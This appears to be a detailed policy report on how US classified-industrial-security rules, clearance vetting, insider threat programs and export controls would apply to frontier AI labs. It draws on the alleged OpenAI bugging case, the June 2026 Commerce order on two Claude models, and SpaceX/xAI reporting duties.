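OpenAI's ads also refer, by their initials, to two posts that § 117.7(b) does not list. A contractor special security officer (CSSO) handles SCI, and a contractor program security officer (CPSO) handles special access programs. OpenAI calls them "customer-designated roles", meaning that they come with a particular government customer's program.

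The extra rules for these programs go beyond the Part 117 baseline and, under § 117.23 of the eCFR text, apply to a contractor through its contracts. A company must accept them before it can negotiate joining a program, so it may have to agree to the security terms while knowing little about the work. For SCI, it must also follow directives from the intelligence agencies, including the construction standards for SCIFs.

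Candidates for OpenAI's special programs post need active Top Secret eligibility, current SCI access and a current counterintelligence polygraph when they apply. They may later have to pass a broader polygraph. Under Part 117, agencies with a policy of using polygraphs may require one, but not everyone with a clearance has to take one. The manager also needs "the judgment and authority to stop or escalate activity" that would break security requirements.

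As SMO, the chief executive must stay fully informed, but access to these programs needs separate approval. Without the customer's approval, the CPSO could not explain a program to the chief executive, who is legally accountable for the facility. Section 117.7 makes no exception for this, so a lab would be wise to settle the chief executive's access before it accepts the work.

### What an insider threat program gathers

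Section 117.7(d) requires a cleared contractor to "gather, integrate, and report" relevant and available information that points to a potential or actual insider threat. Integration matters because one record is rarely enough to reveal a threat. A late-night visit to the office may mean nothing on its own but look more suspicious just after a large download and a failed promotion. To notice this, someone has to see the badge log, the network log and the personnel file together.

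The program's scope depends on two definitions in the eCFR text. An "insider" is a cleared person with authorized access to any government or contractor resource, including buildings, equipment and networks. An "insider threat" is the risk that such a person will use that access to harm national security, whether or not they mean to. Harm to the company's own information counts only so far as it affects the company's duty to protect classified information. The mandatory program can therefore cover a cleared engineer's activity on an ordinary company network, but it does not cover an uncleared colleague's activity on the same network, even if that colleague can copy something far more valuable.

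OpenAI used the same boundary in 2025, when it asked its new head of industrial security to set up insider threat and continuous evaluation programs "for cleared employees." In continuous evaluation, the government automatically checks records on people who already have clearances.

When federal investigators ask about a person, the rule requires a company to hand over personnel and supervisory files, security records, and the security, cybersecurity and human resources records that bear on an insider threat. The rule does not list every record that the program must collect, but a well-run program would probably draw on the same files. The company must also have procedures for monitoring users' activity on classified networks. Users must accept this monitoring and understand that prosecutors or the company may use the results against them.

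Part 117's privacy limits come mostly from other laws. Insider threat staff must be trained in the laws on collecting, keeping and using records, the consequences of misusing them, and the applicable civil liberties and privacy policies. Only privileged users, who have special system permissions, may see the automated logs of user activity. DCSA must try to avoid unnecessary intrusion into employees' personal effects during its inspections. But § 117.7 doesn't limit how long a company may keep the information it gathers or give employees a right to see it, so workers would have to look to privacy and employment law for those protections.

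The rule does not stop a lab from monitoring its uncleared staff as well. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that monitor its own employees, according to a Financial Times investigation reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also warned investors that people keep applying for its jobs under false identities. A program that covered only cleared employees would do little for a lab with that problem, because the government has already investigated those employees.

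### The recording device

Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper, and it held encrypted data. OpenAI concluded that the device had been there for about two days, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarizes a press release from prosecutors.

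Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. They allege that cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. On October 5 he allegedly went in and looked behind the television. That day, security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found a similar recorder along with his wallet and ID. Federal agents arrested him on October 9.

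The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The charge does not depend on whether anyone in the room discussed classified information. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials described an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology.

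Other allegations concern what he did beforehand. He used a workplace tool to look up OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, Bot Mutiny reports. He also used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). A member of the Saudi royal family was in regular contact with him and tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports the FBI's allegation that he used his wife's chatbot account to work out how to plant the recorder. Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought the tickets his wife and infant son used to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

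No court has tested these claims, and he is presumed innocent. A federal judge first ordered him held without bail as a flight risk (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). By late November he was free on bond, and his lawyer said he looked forward to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). In early December prosecutors were asking a judge to revoke the $1 million bond, while the defense said he was obeying its conditions (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

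### Years of staff warnings

Several former employees were not surprised by the discovery. In a story carried by AsiaOne, five people said staff had been raising security concerns with top executives and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some staff came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

Their main complaint was about internal openness. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder once offered some protection, but AI agents can now search through all of it. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

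OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told the reporters that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain its model weights. It has also been tightening security. One of the sources said that in August 2026 an executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. Constantin reports turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and separate areas for public and private meeting rooms. The former employees spoke anonymously and OpenAI has an interest in defending itself, but they agree that access to code was broad and that the company has since restricted sensitive work.

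If those warnings had concerned classified operations, an SMO who ignored them would have found it hard to sign the annual certification to DCSA, but no one has to certify anything to DCSA about a lab's commercial code.

### If the engineer or the room had been cleared

Suppose OpenAI was a cleared contractor, the engineer had no clearance, and the room was an ordinary one. The required insider threat program would not have covered him, because he would not have been an "insider" as Part 117 defines the word. The rule would therefore not have required OpenAI to connect his searches with his visits to the executive floor. OpenAI would still have had to report possible espionage to the FBI and notify DCSA, because that duty covers all of a contractor's locations and does not depend on the suspect's clearance.

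If the engineer had been cleared, even with only the limited access open to non-citizens, the program's duty to gather and combine information would have covered him. The ITPSO's team could have used his searches for meeting rooms and calendars, the documents he opened about executives' travel, and the camera footage. He would also have had to report foreign travel, which might have added to the file. The team would not have seen his wife's chatbot account, since it was not a company resource.

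It is unclear whether the program would have prevented anything. Engineers look up meeting rooms every day, and the searches seem suspicious mainly because of what staff found later. The program would have helped only if someone had connected the evidence before September 28. OpenAI found the recorder after about two days, and the published allegations do not show that monitoring the engineer led to the discovery.

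A secure room would probably have made more difference. In its 2025 ad, OpenAI expects its SCIFs to meet the intelligence agencies' construction standard and TEMPEST, a standard that covers signals leaking from electronic equipment. Staff control who enters such a room and what devices they bring, so an uncleared engineer could not have walked in alone and reached behind the television. But a lab would have little use for a SCIF as an everyday boardroom, because uncleared executives could not come and go freely. Plans for the next model or a deal with a foreign government's fund are also not classified just because they are sensitive, so those conversations would still take place in ordinary rooms.

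If executives had discussed classified information in the ordinary room, that would have been a security problem even without the recorder. Finding the recorder would then have required OpenAI to begin an inquiry immediately into whether someone had compromised the information.

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers see the case as a reason for AI companies to tighten limits on employees' access to sensitive information. A facility clearance would not tighten access across a whole lab. Part 117 does not require a company to divide up a shared repository of unclassified code. OpenAI's restrictions on its commercial research are its own policy, and it could loosen them without asking DCSA.

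## Hiring at a cleared lab: citizenship and personnel clearances

The engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room is a Saudi national. Part 117 would have barred him from nearly all classified work at a cleared lab, but it would not have stopped the lab from hiring him. The citizenship rule applies to duties that may require access to classified information, and most jobs at a frontier lab don't involve such duties.

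Suppose the example lab now has its Secret clearance and wants two more people to work on its Defense Department contract. One is an engineer, a US citizen whose parents and brother live in South Korea, where the brother works for a government ministry. The other is a researcher who designed much of the method the lab uses to train its model. She is an Indian citizen and a US permanent resident.

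### The offer and the questionnaire

Under § 117.10, a lab may request an investigation of someone it does not yet employ only if it has committed in writing to hire the person and the person has accepted in writing. It therefore cannot send DCSA a list of promising applicants to vet. The job must start within 45 days of the government finding the candidate eligible. This route is for people who need access from their first day. The lab could instead hire the candidate immediately for unclassified work and request the investigation then, which would probably suit them better than waiting in their old job.

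The engineer shows the lab's FSO proof of citizenship, gives his fingerprints and fills in Standard Form 86 (SF 86), the government's questionnaire for national security positions. It covers his homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and police record. An AI researcher may have to think about which foreign contacts to list, since the form covers close or continuing relationships and a long-standing co-author abroad may count as one.

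The FSO reviews the form only to check that it is complete. The lab must tell the engineer this in writing, and it may not share his answers within the company or use them for anything else, so its insider threat team cannot search the form for clues. The government has started to replace the SF 86 with a simpler questionnaire, but few of the new forms are in use. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* by the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform, counts only about 300 in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026.

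### How long it takes and who pays

Part 117 lists two tiers of investigation for access to classified information. The lower tier supports Confidential and Secret clearances and the Energy Department's L clearance. The higher tier supports Top Secret clearances, access to sensitive compartmented information, and the Energy Department's Q clearance.

A Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes an average of 197 days from start to finish, according to September 2026 figures in ClearanceJobs. That includes 21 days of initial processing before the investigation starts. A Top Secret clearance takes an average of 243 days, including 20 days of initial processing.

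The Performance Accountability Council projected much shorter government-wide times, about 82 days for the lower tier and 146 for the higher one, against targets of 40 and 75. But these figures exclude the slowest tenth of cases and cover federal employees and soldiers as well as contractors. They also change after publication. Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council first reported 104 days for a Secret clearance in one quarter, then three months later printed 92 days for the same quarter without mentioning the revision. GAO traced some inaccurate figures from 2024 to a calculation error at DCSA. The lab should plan around 197 days, and allow more for an engineer whose case may require inquiries abroad about relatives.

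DCSA's prices are easier to pin down. The rates in DCSA (2025) took effect on October 1, 2026, and the Defense Department would pay these for the engineer:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Secret investigation and decision | $735 |
| Automatic extra check when SF 86 shows foreign ties | $74 |
| Inquiries abroad, if required | $990 |
| Longer interview, if the investigation triggers one | $1,056 |
| Continuous vetting afterwards | $94.80 a year |

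The engineer's vetting could therefore cost $2,855 before the annual fee, almost four times the basic price. A Top Secret investigation and decision costs $6,240. Jones explains in *NISPOM in 2026* that the government customer pays the bill. The lab's main cost is the engineer's pay while he waits, possibly for more than six months, to start the work it hired him for.

DCSA hopes to use AI to speed up background checks. One official described having it make "little tiny decisions" and pass them up to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The headline refers to parts of the process, and a whole case still takes months on average.

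### Foreign ties, money and drugs

Adjudicators judge the engineer against the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which applies across the government. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can ease it. Adjudicators then consider the person as a whole and resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security.

The engineer's difficulty is the guideline on foreign influence. The adjudicator asks whether his relationships with relatives abroad create a heightened risk that someone could pressure or persuade him to act against US interests. Having such relatives does not by itself disqualify him, but his brother's government job counts against him. A long life in the United States, with a home and family there, would count in his favor. So would South Korea's alliance with the United States, although allies also spy. He would probably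 get the clearance. If his brother worked for a Chinese ministry, the same application would be much weaker.

Under the financial guideline, unpaid debts and taxes matter because they can suggest poor judgment or give someone a reason to sell secrets. A large mortgage is not a problem if the applicant pays it on time. Unexplained wealth can also raise concern, but an engineer who made a fortune from his employer's shares can document its source.

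Drug use may be a problem for more people at a San Francisco company. California lets adults use marijuana, but the guidelines follow federal law, and a federal statute bars agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses a controlled substance unlawfully. Past use matters less with time. Lying about it on the form raises a separate concern about honesty, which can be harder to overcome than the drug use.

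### Starting early and staying cleared

DCSA can give the engineer temporary eligibility while his investigation continues, if it has found no information that casts doubt on him. Temporary eligibility normally lasts no more than a year. With it at the Secret level, he could see most Secret material on the contract but not Restricted Data, NATO information or the material that protects government communications. He could not appeal if DCSA withdrew his temporary eligibility.

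The government keeps checking employees after they receive a final clearance. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended periodic reinvestigations for contractors' employees and requires them to complete a new questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. Between questionnaires, automated searches of criminal, financial and other records produce alerts. Employees must also report certain events themselves, including some foreign travel.

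About a quarter of the people in this system work for contractors. ClearanceJobs reports roughly 984,000 of them, while Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports 948,000 from the same meeting, so one of them probably switched two digits. Contractors at the meeting complained that an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new program, and they have no reliable estimate of how long DCSA takes to resolve one. The Department of Homeland Security reported an average of 13 days for its own alerts, 92 percent of them low-risk, but that is weak evidence of how long DCSA takes. A lab that reassigns its engineers every few months would face this delay more often than a shipyard would.

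### If the government says no

If DCSA denies or revokes the engineer's clearance, the lab must cut off his access to classified information immediately, but it does not have to fire him. A company that depends on defense contracts might have no other work for him, but most of a frontier lab's work would remain open to him.

An engineer can contest an adverse clearance decision, largely because of a case brought by William Greene, an engineer and senior executive at an aircraft company. The Navy took away Greene's access to classified information in 1953 over alleged Communist associations. He lost his job and could not find another in aeronautics. The government had relied on reports from informants whom he could not identify or question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorized a program that could take away a man's livelihood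 on such evidence. It did not decide whether the Constitution would have allowed such a program. Executive Order 10865 followed a year later.

Under the process developed from that order, the engineer receives a written statement of reasons and can answer it. He can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, where he can bring witnesses and question the government's witnesses. The losing side can appeal to an appeal board. The order allows the government to withhold some sources and evidence only under set conditions.

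The courts offer much less recourse. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance, partly over past criminal convictions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of that denial. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the executive branch must judge who might betray a secret. Lower courts have applied this reasoning widely. They may still consider whether an agency followed its own procedures, and some constitutional claims remain possible, but a judge is very unlikely to overrule an agency's decision that the engineer's brother poses a security risk.

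### The researcher with an Indian passport

A researcher who is not a US citizen cannot get a personnel clearance, however long she has lived in the United States. At most, DCSA can grant her a limited access authorization (LAA), which Part 117 reserves for "rare circumstances". She is eligible only if she has unusual skills urgently needed for a specific government contract and no cleared or clearable US citizen is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve the authorization. It covers only specified information on that contract, and she cannot have temporary access while she waits for it.

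Her skills would probably qualify, since few people understand a training method as well as the person who designed it. It would be harder to show that no citizen is available, because the lab has 3,000 employees and the agency could ask why she cannot teach one of the citizens among them. The lab would need a problem that depends on her, such as a failure on classified data that her colleagues had tried and failed to explain.

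Even then, § 117.10(k) of the eCFR text rules out a long list of material:

- Top Secret information
- Restricted Data, and formerly Restricted Data on the military use of nuclear weapons
- intelligence information
- communications security information
- anything a US disclosure official has not approved for release to India
- anything whose release to foreigners the government has prohibited, even in part
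- information that came from another government
- NATO information, apart from a narrow exception for citizens of member countries

Two of the main reasons for a lab to seek a clearance therefore do not apply to her. She could not check the model's answers against classified nuclear facts or hear an intelligence briefing about the hackers trying to steal her work. She could see only Secret or Confidential military information that the US government would be willing to share with India.

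She can still train the lab's unclassified model, publish research about it and manage the cleared engineers who adapt it. Contractors must make "every effort" to keep non-citizens out of duties that may require access to classified information, but § 117.10 does not limit her work with the unclassified model.

### No reserve of cleared staff

Under section 117.10(a)(5), a lab must limit its clearance requests to the minimum number of people its contracts require, and it may not use them to build up a "cache of cleared employees." For example, it may not request clearances for 300 citizens now just in case the military needs them later.

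Under the same section, the lab cannot use clearances to vet the staff who look after its model weights. It can ask DCSA to investigate an employee only if that employee needs classified information to perform a classified contract, and the people who could steal the weights may not need any.

The ban makes sense because each investigation uses public money and lengthens the queue, but it leaves the government with few cleared AI experts to call on in an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that most American AI security talent works outside government and that current hiring and clearance procedures are too slow to bring these people in during a national security crisis.

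A lab will still build up a small reserve of employees who are eligible for access. If the engineer finishes his classified contract and moves to another team, he loses his access but can remain eligible. While he stays at the lab, he can usually regain access without a new investigation. The lab can also hire people who already have a clearance, since DCSA accepts an earlier investigation of sufficient scope unless it learns of significant new problems.

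### What discrimination law allows

The lab cannot avoid these complications by hiring only citizens. Federal law (8 U.S.C. 1324b) bars employers with more than three employees from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire, recruit or fire. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green card holders, but not people on temporary work visas. An employer may still prefer a citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen.

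The statute also makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires discrimination by citizenship. The lab can therefore insist on a citizen for the engineer's post, because a non-citizen could not do the classified work. It could not lawfully restrict every research job to US citizens just because some of its researchers might one day join a classified contract. The Indian researcher would have good grounds to complain if the lab turned her down for an unclassified post on that basis.

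Some employers misjudge the scope of the exception. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and wrongly cited export control law as the reason. SpaceX denied discriminating and challenged the department's use of administrative judges. The department dropped the case in 2025, so there was no ruling on what the exception covers.

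Export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, divide people differently from clearances:

| The candidate's status | Can hold a personnel clearance | Has protection under § 1324b | Is a "foreign person" under export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen, by birth or naturalization | Yes | Yes | No |
| Green card holder | No, only an LAA | Usually, but it can lapse if they delay applying for citizenship | No |
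| Refugee or person with asylum | No, only an LAA | Yes | No |
| Holder of a temporary work visa | No, only an LAA | No | Yes |

The researcher therefore counts as foreign for one purpose but not the other, so a lab that keeps a single list of "foreign staff" will get someone's status wrong.

No lab publishes how many of its staff fall into each group. The best available figures come from wider surveys collected in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. MacroPolo, which tracks AI talent, found that 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

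These surveys record where people were born and educated, not their citizenship. Some of the 70 percent are now US citizens and can get a clearance, as the example lab's chief executive did. Still, the figures suggest that many of the best people at a frontier lab either cannot hold a clearance or, like the engineer, would have to explain their family ties to get one. The lab could probably staff a contract that needs 60 cleared people out of 3,000, but a rule requiring clearances for the whole research staff would be harder to meet.

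### The June 2026 order

The Commerce Department imposed something close to such a rule in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, according to DW. Three days later, Commerce told the company it needed a license to release either model to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers. It also cut off its own foreign staff, according to Just Security. Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

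The legal idea behind this, called a deemed export, is older than AI. When a company shows controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, export rules treat the disclosure as an export to that person's country.

It is unclear which employees the order covered. Fortune (2026) reported that it covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic's own statement, quoted by Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), refers to any "foreign national". If the order used the ordinary export-control definition of a foreign person, green card holders should have kept their access. The government had not made the text public when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined the order. Depending on the definition it used, an Anthropic employee with the Indian researcher's status might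 have lost access to a model she had helped to build.

The reported cause was Fable's behavior rather than anything to do with staff. Amazon researchers had got the model to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, according to media reports summarized in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rival models could find them too. Dozens of security executives signed a letter defending the capability as normal for a model that writes secure code.

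A clearance would not have protected anyone from this order. DCSA decides who can see classified information one person at a time, after an investigation and with a chance to appeal. The Commerce Department's order applied immediately to everyone in a legal category and controlled their access to a company's own product. The department did not have to find that any employee was untrustworthy. The engineer with a brother in a foreign ministry would have kept his access because he is a citizen.

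Labs have reason to fear a repeat. According to a report in The Information, cited by Just Security, officials had earlier discussed barring foreign employees from frontier models at all US labs, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after companies objected. The restrictions were lifted only for the two Claude models.

### Vetting by risk instead of nationality

Just Security's article proposes an alternative based on the technology control plans that defense and semiconductor companies already use to set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. At a frontier lab, most foreign employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities would also answer questions about their travel, finances and contacts in certain countries.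 The few who could copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards would undergo something like a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire, the SEAD 4 factors and continuous vetting. The lab would also log employees' queries to its internal models and the models' answers.

The proposal's greatest strength is that it covers the people Part 117 leaves out. A lab can vet the employee who guards its weights even though it can't get that employee a clearance. The proposal also lets the Indian researcher and others like her keep working. That matters to the government as well as to the lab, because China actively recruits AI researchers and would welcome people American labs turned away.

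The proposal is weaker when applied to the two candidates. It covers foreign employees because export law does. But a foreign intelligence service could pressure the engineer through his family as easily as it could pressure a non-citizen, and an export plan gives the lab no reason to question him. It gives the lab no clear reason to question the researcher either, since her green card means she isn't a foreign person under export rules. If the lab questioned her but not him, she could ask why. The lab would do better to vet everyone with access to the model weights, whatever their citizenship, but questions about contacts in particular countries would still mostly affect people from those countries. The lab would need to show that it based its decisions on the answers rather than on a foreign birthplace alone.

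The OpenAI bugging case shows another gap, because planting a recorder requires no access to model weights. A plan that ranked the accused engineer by his technical access might have put him in a low tier. Questions about foreign contacts could have brought up his alleged dealings with a Saudi royal, but only if those dealings had already begun and he answered truthfully, or if the government knew about them and told the company.

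The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America's Research Labs Are Wide Open to Espionage* argues that the number of foreign researchers at national laboratories and universities has overwhelmed traditional vetting, and it calls for AI-driven vetting immediately. The piece concerns publicly funded research, but the same worry applies to AI companies and may be greater there, because stolen model weights cannot be recalled, one insider may be enough to steal them, and a private company has little means of checking what someone did in another country. The government also finds this difficult, which helps explain why it so rarely grants limited access authorizations.

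That is a good argument for closely scrutinizing the small group who can copy the weights, but a poor one for barring foreigners in general. A ban would let through a citizen who has debts or a coerced relative, and the lab would lose foreign employees whom nobody suspects of anything. Even under the milder proposal, some foreign employees would lose particular tasks. Some license exceptions let a lab release controlled technology to citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, so the lab would have to apply for a license for each person. The government's policy is to deny licenses for sharing technical data on weapons with Chinese nationals, and Just Security accepts that labs may have to keep these employees out of some tests.

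The hardest problem is what happens to someone who fails the vetting. California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, requires employers that commission certain background reports to tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written permission and provide a copy on request. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent foreign-influence checks, because a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with a candidate. Just Security suggests that Congress could override the state's rules for a few sensitive jobs, or that federal agencies could keep the evidence and only advise the lab on access. The June 2026 presidential directive on AI in national security already lists personnel vetting among the kinds of help that agencies may offer labs.

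If agencies only advised labs, a researcher could lose her work because of a secret recommendation, based on evidence she could not see, from people she could not question. William Greene was in much the same position in 1953, and he eventually won because the government had run the program that cost him his job. In the researcher's case the lab would make the decision, so she would not even get the hearing that Executive Order 10865 gives a contractor's employee who loses a clearance. If the government helps labs vet their staff, it could offer the same protection, with a written summary of the concerns and a chance to answer them before an independent official. This would slow some decisions, but in the meantime the lab could deny her access to the weights and let her continue other research.

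## SpaceX and xAI: what a cleared company must report

Employees with access to classified information must report foreign trips, arrests and some of their relationships to the government. Their employer must also report on them and on itself. According to The New York Times' *Elon Musk and SpaceX face federal reviews*, published in December 2024, SpaceX and its chief executive had neglected these duties for years. SpaceX has since taken over the AI developer xAI, so the duties now apply at a company that also trains large AI models.

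### The allegations

Citing internal documents and people who knew the company, the newspaper reported that since at least 2021 Musk and his team had left out some details of his travel, such as full itineraries, and some of his meetings with foreign leaders. He had also not reported his drug use. Musk's private guards told SpaceX about some of his activities on each trip, and SpaceX told the government, but these accounts often omitted appointments or what he had discussed at them. When staff asked whether to report things that Musk had posted on X or that the press had covered, senior managers sometimes told them not to.

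The Air Force pays for a special team at SpaceX that does this work. Some team members complained to the Defense Department's inspector general and other agencies. In November 2024 Cody Miller, who worked on clearances at SpaceX, emailed senior executives and accused them of picking which government rules to follow. Human resources called him the same day and pushed him to leave, and he agreed to resign.

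DCSA took more than two years to approve Musk for Top Secret, over twice the average. Around August 2023 the Air Force refused him access to a special access program. A Pentagon official cited his foreign investments and his many contacts with foreign officials, some of which were unexplained. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, declined to discuss Musk but said that such a refusal does not necessarily mean someone is a security risk, because access depends on need-to-know.

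SpaceX, Musk and his lawyer did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment. After publication, Musk wrote on X that "deep state traitors" were coming after him through the press, but he did not address any particular allegation. No federal agency had accused him of disclosing classified material, and The New York Times could not establish whether he had told SpaceX to withhold anything.

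### Three reviews and no published result

The inspector general opened a review in 2024. The Air Force and the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence and security each opened another that November, after questions from Congress. Senators Shaheen and Reed had also asked whether SpaceX should exclude Musk from its government contracts because of his reported relationships with high-level Russian officials.

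The public record appears to contain no findings from any of the three. In December 2024 the journalist Jacob Silverman requested the under secretary's final report. The page tracking his request, Silverman (2024), *Elon Musk Security Clearance Review*, listed no estimated completion date. In March 2025 a watchdog group, CREW (2025), requested records from the inspector general's office. By then President Trump had fired more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, as The War Horse reported. In April 2025 House Oversight Democrats (2025) complained to the department that the investigations of Musk's companies had been compromised.

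The New York Times sued DCSA for a list of Musk's clearances after the agency refused its request on privacy grounds. In October 2025 a federal judge ordered the agency to release the list. Her opinion, *New York Times Company v. United States Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York), relied partly on Musk's own posts about his clearance, his ketamine prescription and his contact with Vladimir Putin. She also cited the public interest in learning how DCSA had responded to what he disclosed. In March 2026 she let the government black out two entries for national security reasons and withhold a second page, according to the Justice Department's *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Defense Counterintelligence & Security Agency* (2026). Even an uncensored list would not show whether Musk had reported his trips.

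Whatever the reviews found, they have not kept Musk away from the Pentagon. He was advising it on a study of war in September 2026, according to Demarest (2026), in *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*. Sources told Novelly (2026), in *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms in congress*, that Congress may look into how the military came to depend so heavily on SpaceX, which is a separate issue. The reviews show that officials thought the complaints worth examining, but not that SpaceX broke a rule.

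### Where xAI fits

SpaceX absorbed xAI and the social network X in February 2026, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). In its *S-1/A*, the preliminary prospectus it filed that June before selling shares to the public, SpaceX reports that federal agencies supplied about one-fifth of its 2025 revenue. Washington Technology notes that the share would probably be higher without the two new businesses.

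SpaceX also warns that some of its government contracts require facility clearances and cleared employees. If it could not obtain or keep them, it might be unable to bid for classified programs, and customers could end existing contracts. Defense contractors commonly give investors this warning. It confirms that SpaceX holds clearances but does not name the legal entities that hold them, so it is unclear whether xAI is one of them.

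If xAI is a separate subsidiary, SpaceX's clearance does not cover it. If xAI's researchers work directly for SpaceX, those without personal clearances would still not have to report their personal travel or debts. SpaceX's own reporting duties would cover them, however, so it would have to tell the FBI about possible espionage at an AI data center, just as it would at a launch site.

The merger may also have required reports. A cleared contractor must tell DCSA about new key managers and about any material change in its foreign ties. If foreign investors in xAI received SpaceX shares in the deal, SpaceX would have had to consider whether that changed the answers on its SF 328.

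### Who reports what

Section 117.8 of Part 117 sets out what a cleared company must report. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (SEAD 3, 2017) sets individual reporting duties for almost everyone with access to classified information. Contractor employees normally report to the FSO, who passes the information to DCSA.

| Event | Who reports | To whom |
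|---|---|---|
| Adverse information about a cleared employee | The company; cleared colleagues alert the FSO | DCSA |
| Suspicious contact, such as an attempt to draw out secrets | The employee, then the company | DCSA, through the FSO |
| Unofficial foreign travel | The employee, before leaving | DCSA, through the FSO |
| Close or continuing relationship with a foreign national | The employee | DCSA, through the FSO |
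| Change of owners, key managers or foreign ties | The company | DCSA |
| Actual, probable or possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversive activity | The company, in writing | The nearest FBI field office, with a copy to DCSA |
| Loss or suspected compromise of classified information | The company, after an immediate inquiry | DCSA, which notifies the contracting agency |
| Cyber incident on an approved classified system | The company, immediately | DCSA |

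Adverse information is anything suggesting that a cleared employee may be unfit to protect classified information. The company must report it even if it has already fired the person. The company must also report when an employee no longer wants access to classified information, and give the reason. If a researcher left a lab's military project on grounds of conscience, the lab would have to report her reason to DCSA.

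What individuals must report depends on their level of access. Someone with Secret access reports arrests, bankruptcy, applications for a foreign passport and approaches from journalists seeking classified information. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid* adds marriage, foreign bank accounts, foreign property and voting in a foreign election for people with Top Secret access. They must also report unusual gains of $10,000 or more, such as an inheritance. Employees of a frontier lab can make far more than that from a share sale, so the FSO would do well to ask DCSA in advance how to treat such gains.

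If an inquiry confirms a loss or suspected compromise of classified information, the company must promptly send an initial report, then a final one that names whoever was mainly responsible and describes any discipline. Section 117.8 requires a graduated scale of penalties for employees who break the security rules, with no exception for executives. Under SEAD 3, an individual who fails to report can lose eligibility for access to classified information.

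Some of the omissions alleged against Musk may not have broken these rules. A travel report under SEAD 3 must contain a complete itinerary and any planned contacts with foreign governments, so leaving out meetings with foreign leaders on a private trip would clearly break the rule. But the Defense Department gave its contractors until August 24, 2022 to begin reporting unofficial travel. According to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, officials had recognized that filing these reports would be hard for an industry with more than a million cleared employees. An omission in 2021 therefore might not have broken any rule, unless a particular contract or program required the report. SEAD 3 also lets each agency decide how to handle travel and contacts that are part of a person's official duties, and the newspaper does not distinguish Musk's official trips from his private ones.

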